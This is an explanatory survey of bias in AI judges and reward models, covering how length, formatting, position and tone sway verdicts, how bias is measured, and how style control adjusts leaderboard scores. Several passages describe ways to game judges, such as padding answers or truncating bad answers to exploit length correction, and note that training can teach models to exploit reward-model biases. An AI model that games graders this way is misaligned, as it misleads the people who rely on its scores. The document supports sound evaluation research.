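# How well can bias be removed from AI judges and reward models?

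## What counts as bias in an AI judge, and how is its removal measured?

An AI judge is a language model that grades answers written by other language models. Developers adopted AI judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and the verdicts now affect public leaderboards, which answer a user sees, and how new models are trained. These verdicts depend partly on things that should not count. A judge may grade an answer higher because it is longer, has headings and bold text, sounds confident, or came first in the prompt. Debiasing means any attempt to remove such influences. How well it works depends a good deal on what one measures and how the verdicts are used.

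AI judges and reward models are mostly used to rank models, select answers or train models. On a leaderboard, a judge compares many models' answers to the same questions, and a statistical model turns the wins and losses into one score per model. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N answers to one question and keeps the one with the highest score. In training, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Any such system is an AI-feedback pipeline. A bias toward bold text can give a model an undeserved rank on a leaderboard, give a user a worse answer in best-of-N selection, or teach a model to write in bold during training.

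### Judges, reward models and two ways of scoring

A judge, in the narrow sense, writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. A reward model reads a question and one answer and outputs a single number. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call text-writing graders "generative judges" and reward models "discriminative judges". Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which a person, or another model, has marked one as better. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give for a question x and answers y₁ and y₂ as

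$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The predicted chance that the answer with the higher reward is chosen depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3. Training adjusts the rewards so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If the chosen answers tended to be longer, some reward for length will improve the fit, whether or not anyone chose them for their length.

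A judge can compare two answers and pick the better one, or grade each answer alone on a scale. Pairwise judging brings out small differences, which is both a strength and a weakness. Single-answer scores are harder to calibrate, since one grader's 6 may be another's 7. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on four open-weight judges, using answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for which people have also compared the answers. The researchers recorded which answer each judge preferred, then told another model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts or fixing its mistakes. The pairwise preference flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with about 9% for the preference implied by single scores. In a separate test with answers of equal quality, single scores tied 85% to 93% of the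 time, while pairwise judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, saw something similar in two OpenAI judges, which picked winners between answers whose average single scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. This counts against pairwise scoring, but the single scores averaged above 9, which left little room for real differences to show. Tripathi and colleagues have better evidence against pairwise scoring. When one answer broke the instructions and sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while single scores still picked out the better answer about as often as before.

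### When a cue is a bias

A cue is any feature of an answer or its presentation that can sway a verdict. Zhou and colleagues write the verdict as a function of the answers' quality at the task, their irrelevant attributes and the context. They define bias as a systematic change in the verdict when the attributes or the context change but quality does not. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 without being misled by a cue has made an ordinary arithmetic error, which debiasing won't correct.

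The definition requires knowing what quality is, which depends on the task. Headings don't affect whether a proof is valid, but they matter if the user asked for a formatted report. Length is harder to classify because a longer answer may be padded or may be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separates these cases with two sets of answer pairs. For 50 expansion pairs, a model lengthened an answer to nearly three times its original length without adding new facts. For 25 truncation pairs, a full answer was paired with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that only counts words picks the longer answer in both sets, while one that evaluates content has no reason to pick the padded answer but should pick the complete one. A fix that makes a judge indifferent to length in both sets overcorrects, because it discards information about quality.

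Even with content held equal, zero preference for formatting may not be quite the right target, because some of what looks like bias could be a mild, sensible preference for readable text. Soumik had two people compare 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullets, bold) and one in plain prose. They preferred the markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are very few, but comparing judges with people is the right check.

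Holding content fixed is harder than it sounds. The obvious shortcut is to take a pile of graded answers and compare the average score of the long ones with that of the short ones. But the long ones may also be more careful, so the comparison credits length with the effect of care. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the influence of a cue on a reward model R as a causal effect instead:

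$$\text{ATE} = E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

Here X is the question, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the same answer with and without the cue. ATE stands for average treatment effect, a term used in medical trials. Nobody has both versions of the answer, so researchers have a language model write the missing one, but the model also changes other things. GPT-4o, for instance, fixes typos without being instructed to. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite twice, once to change the cue and once to change it back, and compare the two rewrites. Both contain the typo corrections, so their effects cancel out.

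They tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter itself should not affect the score. The simple comparison and the single rewrite both found a penalty for starting with a vowel, which grew with the number of typos, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. On real reward models, the double rewrite also found much smaller length effects than the simple comparison, so part of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it. The double rewrite cancels the rewriter's side effects only if they are the same in both directions. That assumption seems safer for sentiment than for length, where one direction adds material and the other removes it.

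### The measures and what each one misses

The most direct measure needs pairs with equal content in which one answer carries the cue. The signed preference score is

$$b = P(\text{judge prefers the cued answer}) - P(\text{judge prefers the other})$$

The bias score b runs from −1 to 1, and a judge that always declares a tie scores 0. Suppose a judge compares 50 pairs of answers, each with one formatted and one plain. It picks the formatted answer 40 times and the plain one 4 times, and declares 6 ties, so b = (40 − 4)/50 = 0.72. Someone then applies a fix and runs the judge on the same pairs again.

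| | Formatted wins | Plain wins | Ties | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 4 | 6 | 0.72 |
| After the fix | 30 | 8 | 12 | 0.44 |
| After a different fix | 22 | 0 | 28 | 0.44 |

The fix removed (0.72 − 0.44)/0.72, or 39%, of the bias, leaving a residual bias of 0.44. With 50 pairs, these figures are imprecise. The 95% interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.89 before the fix and 0.23 to 0.65 after it. The fix in the last row gets the same b, but the plain answer never wins because the fix only makes the judge declare more ties. Ties are correct on these pairs, but a judge that declares them this readily may also do so when one answer is better, which b does not measure.

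Flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when only the cue changes. It can be measured on answers of unequal quality, but it can be above zero even when the cue has no effect, because a judge doesn't always give the same verdict on the same comparison. Yagubyan put each comparison to the same judge 50 times and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Some of this may be a position effect, because the trials also shuffled the order of the answers. The baseline is higher for a before-and-after test, which compares two individual runs. If 14% of runs on a pair go against the majority, two runs picked at random will disagree 24% of the time, so random variation could explain almost all of a 25% flip rate after adding bold text.

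Measures of bias also need to account for the direction in which verdicts change. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) covers judges that label a passage as slanted one way, slanted the other way or neutral, with and without noise in the text. It separates flips that create a slant from flips that erase or reverse one, and notes that a flip rate measured against the judge's own earlier verdict shows stability, not correctness. Zhou and colleagues get closer to measuring correctness with their Bias Sensitivity Rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong once the cue favours the worse answer. The rate was 11.4% for one strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, but much of that probably reflects other changes made in the rewriting, or cues that pulled the opposite way. For this model, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference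 just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). GPT-3.5-Turbo showed a clear bias, with 1,087 verdicts turning wrong and 118 turning right.

The usual measure of bias from presentation order is consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer after the two swap places. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a position flip by the identity of the preferred answer, so a judge that replies "A" both times has flipped. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) also reports position bias as |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|, which can understate how many verdicts depend on the order. If 10% of pairs flip, always in favour of the first slot, position bias is 0.05. If half of those flips favour the second slot, it is 0, though just as many verdicts depend on the order. Repeating a test without swapping the answers doesn't reveal position bias either.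 Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts on reruns (0.992) but had the worst position bias of the 21 judges (0.192). Consistency across orders doesn't rule out other biases, since a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

Another approach puts the cue on the wrong answer and counts how often the judge still picks the right one. In an example about Schrödinger's cat from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation and 4.47 to a version that swapped "superposition" for "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong version's score to 4.66. The benchmark has right and wrong answers in three styles (short, long, and long with markdown) and compares every combination. "Hard" accuracy covers the pairs in which the wrong answer has the richer style. Skywork-Reward,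 among the best reward models of 2024, scored 46.6% on these, slightly below chance. A reward model that had learned to penalise length would do very well on the hard pairs but badly on the "easy" ones, in which style favours the right answer, so a rise in hard accuracy is an improvement only if easy accuracy holds up.

Finally there is agreement with people, the figure that most validation studies lead with. Raw agreement includes matches that would happen by luck, so many researchers prefer Cohen's kappa,

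$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues report that 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench goes with a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance cannot be the whole story, because with their own estimate of one third for p_e the formula gives about 0.78. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the rest.

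Neither version of agreement isolates a bias. When Soumik combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and order swapping in one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. Its bias towards markdown also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73, so the gain in agreement came from something else. Correlations on natural data can mislead in the same way. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.0025), but on Soumik's padded pairs the same model had a b of 0.40 in favour of the longer answer.

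### Verdicts, averages and trained models

A correction can target individual verdicts, the average over many verdicts, or the behaviour of a model trained on the scores. Randomly shuffling the order of answers helps with the average. Every model benefits from the first slot equally often, so the ranking is fair, but any one verdict may still depend on which answer came first. This is good enough for a leaderboard, but it doesn't help a user who receives the answer the judge picked. Statistical adjustments to a leaderboard have the same limitation, because they change the models' scores but not the individual verdicts.

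Partly improving a judge's verdicts doesn't guarantee a fair average either. After its fix, the judge in the worked example has b at 0.44, so a model that always formats its answers would still score 72% against an equally good model that never does, counting ties as half a win. Collecting more verdicts would make that figure more precise but wouldn't correct it. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of distortion by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Under pairwise judging, those models rose well up the rankings.

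Benchmark scores are a weaker guide to how well a reward model works in training than to how well it picks the best of several answers. When Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on their benchmark and used each to pick the best of 16 answers, benchmark score and success at picking correlated at 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about equally good results, and some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they were derived from a different base model than the one being trained.

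*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers part of an explanation. Errors in scoring answers that the model almost never writes hardly affect training. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, because training might otherwise get stuck on it. In experiments with 13 reward models, the correlation between ranking accuracy and improvement after training stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The experiments measured improvement with another reward model, which may have its own biases, but the pattern was similar when a GPT judge did the scoring.

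A bias measured on a fixed set of test answers may do more or less harm in training than its size suggests, depending on how readily the model being trained produces the cue. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures how sensitive a reward model is to a cue, and that it is still unclear how that sensitivity carries over to a model trained on the rewards.

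## How does style-controlled leaderboard scoring work?

Style control adjusts a leaderboard's scores after the voting, without changing the votes. A regression estimates how much features such as length and formatting help an answer on average, and the leaderboard then scores the models as if their answers had the same style. The calculation is the same whether the votes come from people or from an AI judge. Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, applies it to human votes. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two automatic benchmarks, apply it to verdicts by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

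### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

A leaderboard gives each model a single strength score β. With these scores in place of the rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section amounts to

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_A - \beta_B$$

where P is the chance that model A beats model B. The quantity on the left is the log-odds of a win. It is 0 when the models are evenly matched, positive when A is the favourite and negative when B is.

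Predicting log-odds as a weighted sum of inputs is logistic regression, which standard statistical software can fit. Each comparison, or battle, becomes a row of data with one column per model. The row has 1 in the column for the model shown on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The software finds the scores that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so the leaderboard's operators have to fix the level by convention, for example by holding one model at 1,000.

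Style control adds a few more columns to this table. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the August 2024 post in which the research group behind Arena introduced the method there, gives a regression of the form

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_S z_S$$

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, such as length. The matching γ is the change in log-odds per unit of that difference. The software estimates the β's and γ's together. When two answers have the same length and formatting, every z is 0 and the log-odds are β_A − β_B. Style-controlled scores therefore predict the results of battles between answers of equal style, even for models whose answers rarely match their opponents' in style.

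The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of answer length because each model's answers vary in length. If models tend to win more often when their answer is the longer one, the estimate of γ for length goes up. All models share this γ, so a model whose extra length consists of useful explanation loses as many points as a model that pads. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and notes that step-by-step reasoning, for instance, can make an answer both longer and better.

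### Measuring a difference in length

Arena doesn't use the raw difference in tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write). It divides the difference by the sum:

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

The formula measures the difference in length relative to how long the two answers are. It gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, even though both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The result always lies between −1 and 1, so one very long answer can't dominate the fit.

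Arena then standardises the result over all battles, so one unit equals one standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.25, for example, a difference of one unit would mean that one answer was about 1.7 times as long as its rival. Arena applies the same two steps to the counts of headers, bold passages and lists, so their coefficients can be compared with the one for length.

Suppose a model beats its rival with log-odds of 0.40, a win rate of about 60%. Its answers are one standard unit longer, with the same formatting, and the length coefficient is 0.25. Length accounts for 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 of the log-odds, leaving 0.15, a win rate of about 54%. Arena reports scores on a chess rating scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, and controlling for length reduces the model's lead from 69 points to 26.

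A real fit estimates the coefficient and all the scores together instead of subtracting in sequence like this, but the arithmetic shows the size of the effect. The model in the example would still win 60% of its battles if it kept writing long answers.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval applied the same idea to an AI judge a few months before Arena did. The model under test and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the benchmark's 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. AlpacaEval already randomised the order of the answers, but at first it did not correct for length, because people in its data also preferred longer answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier.

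Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts on a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x$$

The θ's are the models' strengths. In the length term, ℓ is the length of an answer and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off at −1 and 1, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth. The last term accounts for the difficulty d of each instruction, since a baseline that is unusually good at coding is harder to beat on coding questions. Each model has its own length coefficient φ, unlike on Arena.

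Dubois and colleagues then ask what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They delete the length term, compute the predicted probability for each instruction and take the average:

$$\text{win rate}^{LC} = 100\cdot E_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x\big)\big]$$

σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The result still behaves like a win rate, in that a model scores 50% against itself and swapping the model with the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%. The researchers estimate the instruction difficulties once, from all models, and then fit each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

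"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested how easily developers could game the score. Six models were each told to be concise, to answer normally or to give as much detail as possible. Across the three instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without length control and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. Over all the models, length control reduced the normalised standard deviation across the instructions from about 25% to 10%.

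On the log-odds scale, the correction removed 78% of the gap between the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo, but only 42% for an older GPT-4 (version 0613) and 33% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

Length control also brought the benchmark's ranking closer to Arena's ranking by human votes. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the increase could be chance (p = 0.07). Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking still reflected people's preference for longer answers. If length had influenced the AI judge no more than it influenced people, removing its effect from the judge's ranking would hardly have improved the match. The most likely explanation is that length influenced the judge more, or that developers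 had tuned their models to the judge. The models that fell furthest on the leaderboard fit the second explanation, because they were mostly open models that developers had trained further on preferences, while the older GPT-4 climbed 20 places.

This kind of correction creates a new way to cheat. Someone could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters and leave its good answers at full length. The model's losses would then coincide almost perfectly with short answers, and the regression would attribute them to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, simple length control raised the win rate from an uncorrected 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty for large length coefficients, which forces the regression to attribute poor results to the model's strength first. This lowered the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

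One simpler correction averages a model's win rate when its answers are longer than the baseline's with its win rate when they are shorter. This "length-balanced" rate cut gameability to 15%, but the truncation trick raised the rate by 40.8 points. If a model has only a handful of long answers, half of its score depends on them. Another correction divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It also left gameability at 15% and was the most resistant to truncation, which raised the score by 3.6 points.

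### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard takes 500 difficult questions from Arena's users and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The judge is shown every pair in both orders. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) applied Arena's version of style control to these verdicts, with answer length and the density of headers, bold text and lists as features. This raised the Spearman correlation between the AI judge's ranking and Arena's style-controlled human ranking from 94.9% to 98.6%.

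They also tried to game the benchmark, by instructing three models to be more detailed, chattier, heavier on markdown or free of it. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

| Instruction to the model | Average tokens | No correction | Style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
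| As much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the score by 9 points without style control and lowered it by 2 with it. The 2-point drop is within the benchmark's usual margin of error, so the advantage disappeared. For all three models, the version without any special instruction scored highest under style control, so removing the formatting didn't help either.

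The markdown version's result is harder to interpret. It scored 7 points below the unmodified model after the correction, although the judge had rated the two about equally before it. The instruction may have made the answers worse while the formatting kept the judge's original scores up. The regression may also have overcorrected, because it deducts points for formatting at a fixed rate, and a model that puts markdown everywhere has probably passed the point where more of it raises the judge's scores. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Across the whole leaderboard, the correction reduced the Pearson correlation between length and score from 0.36 to 0.19 but did not eliminate it.

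### Arena's human votes

On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes. LMSYS began with four style features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. One standard unit of extra length corresponded to about 43 points, and one unit of extra lists to about 5.

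These coefficients depend on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient then included part of the effect of length. The 0.031 coefficient shows only that answers with more lists did slightly better than others of the same length, not that adding a list to an answer would gain it 5 points.

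Style control substantially changed some models' ranks. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and its Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B stayed 6th overall but moved from 4th to 3rd on hard questions. How far a model moves depends on its own style as well as on the coefficients. Controlling for length alone lifted Claude 3 Opus two places, while controlling for markdown alone lifted it eight.

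In April 2025 Arena added emoji and tone to the style features it controls for. People still cast the votes, but a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The ranking changed again. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for their lively style, went down, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 went up. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. For those users the tone was part of the task, so correcting for it discounts something they wanted.

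Arena made style control the default view of its leaderboard in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which lists the original four features, without emoji or tone. Arena's *How It Works* page links to both the style and the sentiment analysis and gives no newer formula, but the *Leaderboard Changelog* records several related changes. Since July 2025 the regression has given more weight to battles between models that appear rarely. In August 2025 the default for the leaderboard of models with web search returned to plain Bradley-Terry, because style affected votes on search answers differently.

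In May 2026 Arena started to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles midway. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the regression for each of these two biases. The method can therefore adjust for any bias that someone can express as a number for each battle.

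Choosing which features to include in the regression means deciding what should count toward a model's score. SEAL Showdown, another leaderboard based on human votes, controls for length, markdown and loading time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, perhaps because waiting made it seem more thorough. Controlling for loading time alone dropped the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th. But a model that thinks for longer may also give better answers, and if so, it deserved some of the places it lost. Length had the bigger effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell from 1st to 4th.

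### Do the coefficients carry over to other votes?

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style coefficients on its own site fairly stable over time in 2025. RSI Arena offers a comparison with a different set of models and voters. In this experiment, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the results blind, at a conference and online. The agents then received the votes on their own models and three more days of training, and people voted again. Huang and colleagues estimated the coefficients separately from 795 human votes in the first stage and 1,096 in the second:

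| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, stage 1 (95% interval) | RSI Arena, stage 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The results for length are compatible with Arena's coefficient of 0.249, which lies inside both intervals. The coefficient for lists was seven to nine times Arena's 0.031, and both intervals lie entirely above that value. Bold text had an effect in the first stage and no visible effect in the second, but the intervals are wide enough that this difference could be chance.

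Several things could explain the gap for lists. Each study standardises over its own battles, so one unit represents a different amount of formatting in each. The voters also differed, and ten models built on one base may resemble each other in substance, which would make style more likely to decide the vote. Whatever the reason, other studies can't simply reuse Arena's coefficients, especially if they use an AI judge, which may respond to formatting quite differently from people. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are right to estimate the effect from their own judge's verdicts.

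With only a few hundred votes, uncertainty in the coefficients also makes the scores less certain. In the first stage, NVIDIA's chatbot, trained from the same base, scored 1,182 points in human ratings, and the best agent-trained model scored 1,161. Style control lowered these scores to 1,095 and 1,094. A different length coefficient within the same interval could have put either model ahead.

Even with style control, one chatbot also gained as its answers got longer. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash increased its median answer length from 61 tokens to 508 between the two stages, and its style-controlled deficit to NVIDIA's chatbot shrank from 207 points to 35. Some of that gain is probably real, because 61 tokens is too short for many questions.

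In the second stage, NVIDIA's chatbot won 39 of 65 targeted battles against the model trained by GPT-6 Astra and lost 18, and the other 8 were undecided. Counting each undecided battle as half a win, that record alone corresponds to a lead of about 116 points, but the two models were 7 points apart under style control.

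## Does a style-controlled ranking measure quality better?

Style control changes rankings, but the new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. The regression finds that longer and more heavily formatted answers win more often, but the votes don't show why. Voters may be swayed by appearance, or more knowledgeable models may also explain more fully and organise their answers better. In the second case, the adjustment lowers those models' scores for answers that really were better.

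### Why votes can't separate bias from quality

The model determines the substance of an answer, which affects the vote. It also determines the answer's length, which may affect the vote on its own. Length is therefore a mediator, a step on a causal path from the model to the vote. Dubois and colleagues call it an undesirable mediator, and their length-controlled win rate estimates the model's effect on the vote, excluding the part that comes through length.

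The diagram needs one more arrow, from substance to length, because a complete answer usually takes more words. That makes substance a confounder, a cause of both length and votes. The model scores in the regression capture how good each model's answers are on average, but not how quality varies from one answer to the next. If models tend to win on the questions they answer in full, the regression attributes some of those wins to length.

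Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call length itself a "confounder" in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the Arena site's version of the post that introduced style control. They add that the definition of a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) raises the same difficulty for tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better.

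In the previous section, one model led its rival by 0.40 in log-odds, and the regression attributed 0.25 of that lead to length. The model's real lead is 0.15 if it padded its answers and the padding misled voters, but 0.40 if the extra length consisted of worked examples that voters read and found useful. The regression estimate is 0.15 in both cases, however many votes are collected, because the votes and lengths are identical.

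The regression also needs the two models' answers to overlap in length. If one model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, the votes give little evidence of how it would do at equal length, and the adjusted score is an extrapolation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this overlap. One model in that study wrote answers that averaged 1,883 characters longer than those of the model it was trained from, and the researchers suspected that its length-controlled win rate was inaccurate.

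### The Compar:IA votes

The most detailed test of style control on human votes uses data from Compar:IA, an arena the French government opened to the public in October 2024. It works much like Arena, except that most of its users write in French. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 137,293 Compar:IA votes that picked a winner. Its main analysis covers the 116 models with at least 100 battles each.

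The researchers measured each answer as it stood when the user voted, which matters because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards. They counted bold passages, headers, list items, code blocks and emoji, and also measured length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. They calculated vocabulary variety as the share of different words within a sliding window of 50 words, which hardly depends on an answer's length. Arena's style control has no measure of vocabulary variety.

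The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it exceeds its rival by one standard deviation in a feature. All the figures are adjusted for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | On its own | With all formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
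| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

An 11% increase in the odds turns an even match into a win rate of 52.6%. The last column uses only the 127,092 battles for which every measurement was available. On those same battles, the figure for bold was +20.4% with formatting features alone, so the drop to +11.0% comes from the added features, not the change of sample. The percentages aren't comparable with Arena's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the raw differences instead of the relative ones.

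So almost half of the apparent effect of bold text came from other features that tend to accompany it. Unmeasured features could account for some of the rest. Vocabulary variety shows how hard it is to decide what counts as style. An answer that names specific people, laws or chemicals uses more different words than a vague one, and few people would call it a bias to prefer the specific answer. The association with vocabulary variety was still +13.3% when the researchers left out capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names, but technical terms could be contributing to it.

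Some of the patterns suggest that users valued formatting where it was useful. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing tasks. Bold text helped in most kinds of task but not in translation, where it has little purpose, although the translation estimate is imprecise. These comparisons rely on an unvalidated keyword classifier. Extra length also mattered far more among short answers (+44.6%) than among long ones (+6.3%). This could be because short answers left out things users wanted, but a preference for length itself that weakens as answers get longer would produce the same pattern.

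Other evidence fits the view that formatting sways people who haven't read closely. In the full regression, the advantage of bold text was 15.8% when users voted after one exchange and 3.1% when they voted after several, while vocabulary variety mattered about equally in both cases. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the platform and its data, warns that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully. After several turns, users have seen how each model handles corrections and may rely less on appearance. But users choose whether to continue, so those who do may differ in other ways from those who don't.

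Models that used more formatting on average tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60 before style control and 0.46 after it. This could be because voters like formatting or because capable models happen to format well.

The choice of features had a large effect on the ranking. Controlling for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Controlling for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

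### Agreement with outside benchmarks

If style control removes bias, the adjusted ranking might agree better with tests that don't depend on anyone's preferences. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven such benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, science and programming. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

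| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw ranking | Formatting control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

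Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but every 95% interval for the change includes zero. For the Epoch index, the interval runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so a modest improvement is still possible. The seven declines are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the benchmarks share many of the same models and every comparison uses the same two rankings. Full control lowered the correlation on six benchmarks and raised it on one, but none of these differences was clear either.

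Even a definite decline in the correlation with capability tests wouldn't prove that formatting is part of quality. If voters are biased towards bold text and stronger models use more of it, the bias raises those models' rankings, and removing it could lower the correlation even though the ranking had become fairer. The benchmarks also measure something different from what Compar:IA's users wanted. The largest group of requests was for explanations, and a clear layout can improve an explanation without making the model better at mathematics.

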